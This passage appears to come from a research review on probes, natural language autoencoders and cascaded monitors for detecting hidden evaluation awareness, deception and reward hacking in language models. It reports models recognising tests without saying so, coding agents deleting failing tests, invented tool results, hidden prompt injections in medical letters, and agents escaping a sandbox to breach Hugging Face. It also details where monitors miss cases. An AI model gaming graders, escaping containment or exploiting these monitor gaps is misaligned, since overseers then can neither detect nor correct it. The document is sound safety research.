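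These percentages depend on the rule that one description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If the NLA and grader wrongly reported awareness in one description per 1,000, independently each time, the rule would flag about 5% of transcripts that had none. The low figure for real conversations suggests that errors are rarer than that on ordinary text, but they could be more common on text that resembles a benchmark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly the model suspects a test.

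They ran two further checks. In the first, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, and internal awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them, although several of the changes were within the noise. In the second, they computed a steering vector, the difference between the model's activations on a prompt announcing a test and on a matched control prompt. Adding this vector raised internal awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the vector lowered it.

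*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that these checks can't show that the model believes it is being tested, because a state that registers artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. The objection is weaker for the steering result, since the steering vector comes from an explicit announcement of a test. Either state would give a developer reason for caution if it changed the model's behavior.

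The developer can also use steering to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, repeat the test and see whether the model behaves worse. In the Opus 4.6 audit, the model showed enough awareness to suppress on three of nine alignment evaluations. On those three, both its internal and stated awareness fell steadily as the researchers subtracted more of the steering vector.

### What only the comparison can show

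Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, covers both measuring evaluation awareness and inhibiting it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on that card, reports signs of unstated awareness in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite. It also breaks the results down by turn:

| Signs of evaluation awareness in a turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
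| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Clear internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Stated only | 0.8% |
| Both internal and stated | 0.3% |

The text showed awareness of being tested in 1.1% of turns, but a reader could not tell from it whether the model was unaware in the rest or just didn't mention it. The activations showed awareness in 6.8% of turns, though someone reading only those would not know how often a trace monitor would have caught it too. Comparing the two shows that about 96% of the turns with clear internal signs contained no statement of awareness. A developer needs that figure to decide how reassuring it is when a trace never mentions a test.

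The internal measure also misses awareness that the model states outright. The model stated its awareness in 1.1% of turns, and in most of those (0.8% of all turns) the internal measure gave no clear sign of it. On the Opus 4.6 blackmail test, stated awareness was higher than internal awareness. Random sampling is part of the reason, because 50 tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss the relevant passage. But the NLA's descriptions didn't mention a test even at tokens next to the model's own remark about one. Researchers found this failure only because they could use the trace to decide where to look.

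The two readings are slight substitutes when used as alarms, by the test for detectors, because together they find awareness in 7.6% of turns, while their separate rates add up to 7.9%. They are complements for measuring what traces leave out, since neither is useful for that without the other.

The same comparison can cover other omissions, such as the faked task completions that trace monitors missed in Guan and colleagues' tests. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the runs in which it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of the activations contained phrases such as "mock license records", but the rate of such descriptions varied too much between training runs to be useful for comparing different NLAs. They also mention cases from Claude Opus 4.8's training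 in which NLA descriptions suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its output referred to one.

### Whose knowledge a verbaliser reports

A verbaliser is a language model with its own knowledge, so a correct description may not have come from the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argued this from a series of experiments in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information privileged if it can be obtained from a model's internals but not by prompting the model. They tested two methods that predate NLAs: Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a model that hasn't been trained to interpret activations, and latent interpretation tuning, which trains a verbaliser to answer questions, much as in an activation oracle.

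The first experiment removed the activations and reused questions from earlier tests of verbalisers, such as which currency a country uses. Given only the input text, Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% of them correctly, the same as the trained verbaliser. Ministral 8B scored 68% from the text and 61% with the verbaliser. The second experiment used a model trained to recover the input text from the activations. Answering from the recovered text matched the trained verbaliser on most types of question. High scores on such a benchmark therefore don't show that a verbaliser reports anything beyond the prompt.

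The next experiment used facts that the target had learned and the verbaliser had not. Li and colleagues invented people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and fine-tuned the target on their biographies. The prompts mentioned the person but not the attributes. The table shows accuracy on the person's country.

| Attributes of the invented people | Text only | Trained verbaliser |
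|---|---|---|
| Typical for someone with that name | 36% | 72% |
| Shuffled between people | 2% | 3% |
| Invented, like the people | 0% | 0% |

The 72% score fell to almost zero when the country could no longer be guessed from the name, so it is weak evidence that the verbaliser was reading the target model. When the verbaliser read activations from the target model trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones that model had learned.

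A failure like this could also mean the facts were missing from the activations. Li and colleagues therefore reversed the setup so that the verbaliser had the invented facts and the target didn't. An accurate reading of the target would have scored zero. The trained verbaliser scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute. Some of that may be guessing from a short list of options, but the target didn't have the list either.

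The objection applies to evaluation awareness. The NLA for Opus 4.6 is a copy of Opus 4.6, and on SWE-bench its descriptions sometimes named the benchmark. The activation might contain enough of the problem's text for the verbaliser to recognise the benchmark even if the target had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this is less likely than when the model is asked a follow-up question, because the verbaliser sees only one activation, not the whole conversation.

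### How far the replies go

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled facts, using oracles with much more varied training. Each oracle had been trained only on the original model, so its training did not include the invented biographies. On open models, accuracy was about 14%, compared with about 5% for an untrained oracle, and it reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. They also tested models trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

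In these cases neither the prompt nor the oracle's training contained the answer, so at least some of it must have come from the activations. That disproves the strongest version of the objection, but most of the answers were wrong. The oracles also tend to answer even when their confidence is low. A developer can't tell from a single answer whether it came from the target, the oracle's knowledge or a guess.

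It would help to use a verbaliser that hasn't been trained on what it is supposed to find. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that an NLA trained on one model still works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss in FVE. Auditors could therefore use the original model's NLA to look for what the fine-tuning added. Anthropic's auditing game lacked this safeguard. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive, and the NLA started as a copy of that same model. An auditing agent with the NLA identified the motive in 12–15% of runs, against less than 3% without it. This shows that the NLA helps an auditor, but the information may have come from the verbaliser's weights, which had been through the same training, rather than from the activations.

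Whether descriptions tell a monitor more than the text does depends partly on how well the monitor reads. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it did better from NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better still from the text alone. A stronger reader could therefore get the information from the text, which fits Oldfield and colleagues' finding that a model can regenerate, from a saved transcript, most of what activation monitors use.

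In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, using behaviour that no one had planted. An automated investigator looked for odd responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict which edits would change a behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with a tool that read the activations. NLAs, activation oracles and sparse autoencoders did not improve its predictions.

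The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered. So if a description mentions a hint that the trace omits, the hint may have influenced the answer. To show that it did, researchers still have to remove the hint and rerun the model, or intervene on the activations.

### A test on manipulated medical summaries

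In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) tried a released NLA as a monitor for Gemma 3 27B in clinical tasks. They hid instructions in 50 hospital discharge letters and 19 medical images. One instruction told the model to write a cheerful summary that left out the patient's diagnoses, and the other told it to favour two particular drugs while presenting the advice as neutral. They presented each instruction either as an ordinary-looking style guide or with forged markers between conversation turns.

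A language model without access to the input then judged whether there had been an attack, using either the answer or the NLA's descriptions of the activations at every token of the answer. The table gives the detection rates for the discharge letters.

| Hidden instruction | Form | From the answer | From the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out diagnoses | Style guide | 4% | 98% |
| Leave out diagnoses | Forged markers | 2% | 90% |
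| Favour certain drugs | Style guide | 24% | 78% |
| Favour certain drugs | Forged markers | 0% | 14% |

On unaltered letters and images, the judge raised a false alarm in at most 5% of cases from either source. So the verbaliser was not inventing attacks, which answers one version of the privileged-information objection. Hauke and colleagues accept that the objection otherwise stands. The hidden instruction was part of the model's input, so the descriptions may only have repeated text that a monitor with access to the input could have read directly. They kept the input from the judge because the same instruction might hijack the judge.

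The monitor did worst on the most effective attack. With forged markers, Gemma recommended one of the two drugs in all 50 letters, and the judge caught 7 of them. On Llama 3.3 70B, the monitor flagged this attack no more often than it flagged clean letters (12%), although it still caught nearly all the instructions to leave out diagnoses.

Hauke and colleagues compared the descriptions only with the final answers, so the gains over a monitor that reads the reasoning trace could be smaller. Even the answers sometimes revealed the attack. In 30 of the 50 letters with a style guide about drugs, Gemma justified its choice by citing an "institutional prescribing note". The judge caught 12 attacks from those answers, and 11 of the 12 answers contained such a remark. Gemma might have mentioned the note more often in a reasoning trace.

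## Using reasoning traces to label data for interpretability

Unlike a natural language autoencoder, a probe needs labelled activations. To train a probe for doubt, researchers need activations from when the model was in doubt and from when it wasn't, but they can't observe doubts, plans or intentions directly. They face the same problem when they check whether a sparse autoencoder feature is labelled correctly. A readable trace provides candidate labels. If a model writes that the user may be testing it, researchers can label the activations at those tokens as suspicion of a test.

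### Tagging sentences by what they do

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, used GPT-4o to tag the sentences in traces from small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The traces came from 500 tasks, ranging from spatial puzzles to scientific reasoning. The tags included adding knowledge, testing an example, expressing uncertainty and backtracking (abandoning one approach for another). For each tag and layer, they computed a difference of means:

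u = (mean activation at sentences with the tag) − (mean activation over the whole dataset).

They included the token just before each tagged sentence because the processing that leads the model to backtrack may occur before it writes "wait". To choose a layer, they estimated how much adding u at each layer would change the model's next-token predictions. They ruled out early layers because the directions there mostly reflected particular words.

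The researchers then added or subtracted each direction while the models worked on 50 new tasks. Adding the backtracking direction made the models change approach more often, and subtracting it made them change approach less often. The directions for uncertainty and example testing likewise increased those behaviors when added and reduced them when subtracted. These specific effects suggest that the tags picked out something the models use.

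The test still measured a change in the text, so a direction that merely made the model write "wait" could have passed. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) addresses this objection. It took a backtracking direction from a base model and added it to a reasoning model trained from that base. The direction induced backtracking even though it didn't directly favour backtracking words. Directions from later layers did favour those words, but they were less effective for steering. This suggests that the labels had led researchers to something that comes before the choice of words.

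### Choosing which steps to study

Tags can also help researchers decide which parts of a long computation to examine closely. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 traces, averaging 144 sentences, from a 14-billion-parameter model working on difficult mathematics problems. Like Du and colleagues, they measured a sentence's importance by resampling, comparing the final answers from 100 continuations that kept the sentence with those from 100 that started just before it. From the second set they used only the continuations in which the model wrote something with a different meaning, because a near-copy reveals little about the sentence's importance.

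By this measure, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more than those that carried out calculations. Under forced answering, calculations had the largest effect. One problem shows why the methods can disagree. The task is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, and the model starts working towards an answer of 20, since each of the five digits converts to four bits. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary. A sentence that proposes checking the conversion doesn't yet contain 19, so forced answering would measure little effect from it, even if the correction depends on it.

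The tags also helped interpret some of the model's attention heads, the components that select information from earlier tokens. Certain heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly ones about plans, doubts or checks. Removing these heads lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. But the attention a sentence received from them was only weakly related to its effect on later sentences, with an average rank correlation of 0.22. The tags and importance scores are therefore more useful for choosing what to investigate than for explaining what a particular head does.

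### Teaching a decoder to read latent reasoning

When a model reasons in vectors, there are no sentences to tag, but researchers can train it on problems whose solutions someone has already written out. In Wei, Liu and colleagues' *SIM-CoT* (2025), the model computes a fixed number of vectors z₁, …, z_K before it answers, feeding each one back in as its next input. During training, a second language model, the decoder, receives only zₖ and has to write step k of the solution, such as "12 × 3 = 36". Its loss is

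L = −Σₖ Σₜ log p(yₖ,ₜ | zₖ, yₖ,₁, …, yₖ,ₜ₋₁),

where yₖ,ₜ is token t of step k. Training combines this with the usual loss on the final answer.

The extra supervision was mainly meant to improve performance, and it raised a small GPT-2 model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 36.6% to 44.8%. Developers can discard the decoder after training, or keep it to translate each vector into a readable step. But the loss also changes the model that produces the vectors, so the decoder isn't an independent tool for interpreting them. Training encourages the model to store one written step in each vector, but doesn't ensure that the answer depends on the step the decoder recovers.

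*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested whether the decoder's text helps a monitor detect answers that a hint had changed. The labels came from running the model with and without the hint, so they didn't depend on any trace. The decoder's text did not improve detection on either mathematics or common-sense questions. On the common-sense questions, it followed the same uninformative pattern, beginning with "People", for every vector. The logit lens, a simpler method that applies the model's output layer directly to a vector and lists the words it favours, improved detection in mathematics and needs no training on written steps.

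The test used a model with only 1 billion parameters. Ferreira and colleagues also cite evidence that such models answer common-sense questions just as well without their latent vectors. If so, the vectors may have contained little information for the decoder to recover.

### Labelling evaluation awareness from traces

In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) used reasoning traces to label test awareness, a trait that matters directly for safety. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests, in which one version mentioned a plausible website and the other an obviously fictitious one. A language model read the resulting traces and marked the exact passages that expressed suspicion of a test. They then trained linear probes to separate these passages from passages in traces with no such suspicion. The probes were 92.7%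 to 95.4% accurate on held-out passages for three 32-billion-parameter models.

For one of the models, QwQ-32B, they compared four places to read the activations:

| Where the probe reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average over the marked passage | 95% |
| Last token of the passage | 92% |
| End of the reasoning | 85% |
| Last token of the prompt | 71% |

Knowing where the thought occurs makes the probe more accurate. But some of that accuracy may come from words like "testing" in the passage itself, which a trace monitor could read without a probe. The 71% accuracy measured before the model has written anything (guessing would give 50%) is probably a better guide to what a probe could do when the model keeps its suspicion out of the trace.

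Abdelnabi and Salem also edited the models' weights along the probe's direction. In QwQ-32B, this could raise stated awareness on a set of harmful requests from 22.9% to 54.7%, or lower it to zero. In Qwen3-32B, reducing awareness made the model carry out harmful tasks involving realistic data twice as often. This change in behavior is stronger evidence that the labels captured something important than a change in stated awareness alone would be.

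Some models' reasoning traces contain too few examples to label. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open models on scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave and found that most of them almost never said they were being evaluated.

### The selection problem

Trace labels come only from runs in which the model writes its thought down. Suppose 1,000 runs have some trait, such as the model suspecting that it is being tested, and the model states it in 600 of them. Researchers train a probe on some of these 600 runs and test it on the rest, where it catches 95%. If the probe catches only 50% of the 400 runs where the model doesn't state the trait, it finds about 570 of the stated cases and 200 of the unstated ones, so its true recall is 77% rather than the 95% measured in the test.

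In general, if the model states the trait in a share s of cases,

true recall = s × (recall on stated cases) + (1 − s) × (recall on silent cases).

The researchers in this example can measure only the first recall. Recall on silent cases could be anything from 0 to 100%, so true recall could be anywhere between 57% and 97%. A developer most needs to know the recall on silent cases, because a good trace monitor can already find the 600 stated cases, and the probe's contribution is finding the 200 silent ones.

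The problem gets worse as models state less of what they recognize. The UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models whether an interaction they had just finished was a test, and also counted how often they mentioned a test unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the results shown in the first two rows below. The other rows apply the formula, assuming that the answers to the direct question give the true rate of recognition and that the probe's recall stays at 95% and 50%.

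| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the test when asked | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned it unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Implied share of cases stated | 88% | 5% |
| True recall of the probe | 90% | 52% |

Asking a model about tests can itself prompt it to recognise one, so 5% may be too low. Even so, a probe could score 95% on stated cases from both models while missing a much larger share of all cases in the newer one.

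Researchers can mislabel data by treating a run as a negative example because its trace doesn't mention the trait. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models that had learned to add type hints to their Python code more often when the context looked like a test. They resampled the traces until no detectable mention of a test remained, but the models still added type hints more often in test-like contexts, by 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another. A probe trained with such runs as negative examples learns to ignore cases where a model recognises a test without saying so.

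Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, measured a similar effect in reward hacking, where a model games the grader instead of doing the task. For example, a coding agent may delete a test that its program fails, a shortcut that succeeds only if the remaining tests pass. They trained two sets of monitors on coding runs from Qwen3-8B. For the first set, they labelled successful shortcuts as positive and failed ones as negative. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, these monitors recognised successful shortcuts with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.99. Their AUROCs for recognising all shortcut attempts were 0.13 to 0.65, so some of them tended to rank attempts below honest work. Monitors trained with all attempts labelled positive reached 0.96 to 0.998. Silent and stated recognition may differ less than failed and successful shortcuts do, but the experiment shows that a detector trained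 on partial labels can score well against those labels and still do badly at detecting the broader behaviour.

### A model with a visible sign of silent recognition

To measure recall on silent cases, researchers need to know when the model has recognised a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to show this in its answers, using about 164,000 invented documents describing AI models that put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training on edited traces removed most mentions of tests from the model's reasoning, but the model kept using the sign.

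The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 5% of answers to a set of harmful requests. When the system prompt announced an evaluation, the rate on the harmful requests rose to 94.3%. When the prompt ruled out an evaluation, the sign almost disappeared on every benchmark tested. This is good evidence that the sign tracks something about evaluation, not only the format of the question.

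The team then tested ten probe directions. Six came from traces in which the original model had stated its awareness, and four came from pairs of template prompts, such as one saying the model is talking to a real user and one saying it is talking to an evaluator. The probes worked best on activations from just before the reasoning began, where the best trace-trained probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks and the template directions had medians of 0.45 to 0.56.

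Traces were therefore the better source of labels, but the resulting probes were still poor. Even the best probe scored close to chance on two of the benchmarks. Its highest score, 0.85, came from a benchmark where the first word of the prompt is almost enough to predict whether the sign will appear. The Jacobian lens, which needs lists of relevant words but no labelled examples, did slightly better, with a median of 0.717 for the best of its 22 versions.

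The low scores may have causes other than silence. The probes were trained on the original model and applied to a retrained one, whose activations may represent tests differently. The sign also appeared mainly on exam-like questions and hardly tracked the original model's remarks about what a user might intend. A probe trained on such remarks could therefore detect silent suspicion of a user even if it failed here.

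### Labels that don't come from reading the trace

Whether interpretability researchers need traces to label their data depends on the trait they are studying. They can label a harmful reply or a deleted test from what the model did. Jiang and colleagues labelled shortcuts from the final code and tests, and in an audit of 305 runs, human reviewers with help from a language model agreed with 97% of the labels. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reads activations during the reasoning, but its judge decides from the answer whether the model gamed the task. Some test suites for trace monitors, like Guan and colleagues', compare runs with and without a hint, and researchers can use them in the same way to test tools that read a model's internals. Each method like this that works makes interpretability less dependent on readable traces, which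 weakens one way the two programmes complement each other.

Another alternative is to use templates. Chrabąszcz and colleagues inserted texts from existing safety datasets into a fixed question about whether the text was harmful, and used the datasets' own labels. They compared probes trained on this data with probes trained on traces the models generated. The table shows how well each type of probe predicted harmful replies, using the running maximum over tokens.

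| Model | AUROC from templates | AUROC from generated traces |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, distilled from R1 | 94.5% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3, four sizes | 94.5–96.6% | 95.7–97.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 86.2% | 96.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.7% | 93.4% |

They conclude that templates are nearly as good as generated traces, and this holds for the Llama and Qwen models. For the Gemma models, the result depends on how the probe combines tokens. When the probe used an average instead of a maximum, templates beat generated traces on the smaller model (95.3% to 92.9%) and came close on the larger one (90.3% to 92.6%).

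In both conditions, the labels came from outside the reasoning. For the generated traces, a classifier judged whether the final reply was harmful. The comparison therefore shows that a harmfulness probe can be trained without the model's own traces, but not that templates could replace traces as a source of labels for doubts or plans. Writing a template that contains harmful text is much easier than writing one that reliably makes a model doubt its own reasoning. Chrabąszcz and colleagues used only templates for predicting mistakes in mathematics, and the ordinary probes had AUROCs of 66% to 76% on one dataset and 31% to 76% on another.

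A probe built from templates also depends on how the researcher words them. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built evaluation-awareness directions from 36 pairs of wordings while keeping the tasks identical. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and the probe's score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the wording. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings averaged 0.37. Noël recommends using many wordings, since adding more test questions barely helps.

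*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a related probe failure in models that decide whether to intervene in a group conversation. Probes trained on reconstructed three-line contexts performed near chance on complete conversations.

When a template probe and the reasoning trace disagree, comparing them doesn't show which is wrong. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that template directions separated test prompts from ordinary ones in six open models, with AUROCs above 0.7 at the best layer. But the probe's score for a prompt had a correlation of less than 0.19 with how strongly the model's output expressed awareness of being tested. The probe might be detecting awareness that the models didn't state, or something else about the prompts. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs expressed no awareness, so there was also little variation for the probe's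 score to correlate with.

### Labels from facts in the context

Researchers can often label deception using a fact from earlier in the conversation, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did. Many of their training transcripts begin with an answer already known to be honest or deceptive, followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of "Yes" or "No". The correct label doesn't depend on which model processes the transcript, so the same transcripts can train probes for many models. Only 5.5% of the transcripts contain any reasoning.

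This method also produces far more data. The full set has 163,016 transcripts, while Abdelnabi and Salem's traces gave them between 215 and 495 training passages per class. An estimated 0.74% of the transcripts are labelled wrongly. The probes were still improving at detecting sabotage by AI agents when the training data ran out.

The probes also worked on lies that the context doesn't expose. On politically sensitive questions, where models developed in China sometimes give answers they have reason to know are false, AUROCs were at least 98% for all but the smallest model. In another test, a hint led models to abandon an answer they had given in all ten neutral runs, and the best probes did well on most of the models. Results were more mixed for eight models trained to deny a hidden goal. AUROCs were above 90% for five, 81% and 83% for two, and 63% for the last. On these models, comparing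 how likely the model was to admit or deny lying when asked worked about as well as the probe.

These results show that probes for lying need very few traces in training. But Hollinsworth and colleagues still used traces to choose the cases for the hidden-goal test. They kept a lie only if a CoT monitor had flagged it, and an honest denial only if the monitor had not. The test therefore excluded lies that left no sign in the trace, and removing the reasoning before probing doesn't correct for that. The labels in the tests on political questions and hints came from other evidence, so those tests are better guides to how the probes handle lies that a trace monitor would miss.

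## Monitors that combine probes with trace reading

A probe is cheap enough to run on every transcript, but having a language model read every transcript can cost as much as running the model it monitors. Developers therefore often use a cascade, in which the probe selects the transcripts that the language model reads. How much a cascade catches depends on which detector's result is final and how often both detectors miss the same case.

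### OpenAI's four layers

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for those tests, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) notes. In October the company described an expanded system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). It has four layers:

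- **Layer 0:** Probes scan the model's activations. OpenAI tunes them to catch as many cases as possible, even if that means more false alarms.
- **Layer 1:** A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning trace and tool use.
- **Layer 2:** An investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the agent's whole history and run code in isolation.
- **Layer 3:** For sensitive work, a further investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other outside records before deciding whether to alert a person.

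OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the transcripts that the probes don't flag. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that reinforcement learning runs for frontier models and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer because of the probes' sensitivity.

When OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from July through the new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes the company's view that this would have given responders time to step in. But OpenAI had strengthened the monitors in response to this incident, so the replay is little evidence of how they would perform on unfamiliar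 incidents. It also tested the system as a whole, so it doesn't show what the probes contributed.

A live case followed in September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. If this was one of the frontier training runs that skip the probes, the later monitoring layers caught it.

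False alarms limit how many alerts these monitors can send to a person. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can page a responder at any hour. Alerts from most other traffic wait for working hours, and OpenAI has turned off paging for internal Codex use. The company has not published detection rates.

### What the random sample buys

Suppose a developer has a million transcripts and the probes flag 2% of them, or 20,000. The reviewer reads those and a random 5% of the other 980,000, which is 49,000 more. At 10 cents each, reading these 69,000 transcripts costs $6,900, compared with $100,000 for the full million. The random sample accounts for $4,900 of the $6,900.

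OpenAI includes the sample because it doesn't yet know whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. Suppose the later layers confirm 1,400 cases of misbehaviour among the flagged transcripts and 30 in the sample. Each sampled transcript represents 20 unflagged ones, so the probes missed about 600 cases and caught about 70% of the total. Because this estimate is based on only 30 cases, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 400 to 860. If the later layers confirmed no cases in the sample, OpenAI could be 95% confident that reading all the unflagged transcripts would reveal no more than about 60.

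The sample finds only 30 of the 600 missed cases, so it is weak as an alarm. It does much better when misbehaviour spans many transcripts. If 50 agents take part in a break-in and the probes flag none of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

The estimate also needs an accurate reviewer. If the reviewer wrongly flags one harmless transcript in 1,000, it will add about 49 false cases to the 30 real ones in the sample. Multiplying all 79 by 20 would give an estimate of 1,580 missed cases instead of 600. So the investigating agents are needed for measurement as well as for alerts.

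The 30 confirmed misses can also serve as training examples for the probes. They are more useful than 30 more examples of what the probes already catch, and some may come from transcripts where the agent's misbehaviour was visible in its actions but not in its reasoning. However, a probe trained on the reviewer's verdicts will tend to learn the reviewer's mistakes too. Network logs are a better source of labels where they exist, because they can reveal a break-in that the reviewer didn't recognise.

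### Cascades at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The best published figures on cascades come from systems that detect misuse by people. The text monitors in these systems read prompts and replies, not agents' reasoning traces, so the figures are only indirect evidence about trace monitoring.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their cascade treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, treats it as an attack if the score is above an upper threshold, and otherwise sends it to a language model. The team scored each method by a weighted error rate, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack.

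A cascade of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash that sent 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either alone. Even a cascade that cost about one-fiftieth as much to run as Flash had a lower error than Flash. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain, but the saving is large either way. The probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models.

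A cheap probe can improve on a language model if the two have different weaknesses. The table shows the share of attacks each missed.

| Kind of attack | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Newly generated jailbreaks | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe needed a new design to reach its 3.0% miss rate on very long prompts. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks, and an ordinary attention probe missed 88%, because a short harmful passage has little effect on an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The new probe takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest one. Agents' transcripts can also be very long, so a probe that works on short conversations could fail as the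 first layer of an agent monitor. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged traffic would help expose such a failure.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a system built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an earlier version, a small language model read all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. The small model accounted for about 77% of the cost because it read everything. A redesign, whose main change was to replace the small model with a linear probe, made the system eight times cheaper than the earlier version and more than 40 times cheaper than having one large classifier read all traffic.

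*AI safety at the frontier*, a research digest, puts the share of traffic that the probe passes on at about 5.5%. Removing the small model leaves 23% of the original compute, and passing on about half as much traffic reduces this to around 13%, or an eighth, which roughly accounts for the saving. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the total compute overhead at about 1%. In a trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the original version.

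These designs differ in what happens when the probe is confident and the text looks innocent. In a simple cascade, the language model makes the final decision and clears the case. Anthropic's second stage combines the probe's score with the text classifier's, at weights of 0.55 and 0.45, so a strong enough signal from the activations can outweigh harmless-looking text. In the Google DeepMind cascade, a prompt with a very high probe score never reaches the language model, so the language model can't clear it. This choice matters even more for monitoring agents, because a probe is most valuable when the misbehaviour is unverbalised, and a reviewer that sees only the transcript will tend to dismiss those cases.

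### Misses that coincide

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes its safeguards as layers that reduce dependence on any single one. How far they do so depends on whether the layers fail on the same cases. If two detectors have miss rates m₁ and m₂, and their misses have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss a case is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

With miss rates of 0.2 and 0.3, the first term is 0.06 and the square root is about 0.183. Both detectors miss the same 6% of cases if their misses are independent, and about 15% if the correlation is 0.5. For these miss rates the correlation can't exceed 0.76, at which point the weaker detector catches nothing that the stronger one misses.

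Those figures apply when either alarm is enough. In a simple cascade, a case gets through if either detector misses it, so correlation has the opposite effect:

| Correlation of misses | Missed when either alarm is enough | Missed when both must flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 11% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 35% |
| 0.76 | 20% | 30% |

The right-hand column shows why OpenAI tunes its probes to catch as much as possible. If accepting more false alarms cuts the probe's miss rate from 20% to 2%, a cascade with independent misses will miss 31% of cases instead of 44%, close to the reviewer's own 30%. The cascade then saves money and detects almost as much, but it can't catch more than the reviewer would by reading everything. Catching more requires a probe that can raise an alarm, or at least influence the verdict, without the reviewer's agreement.

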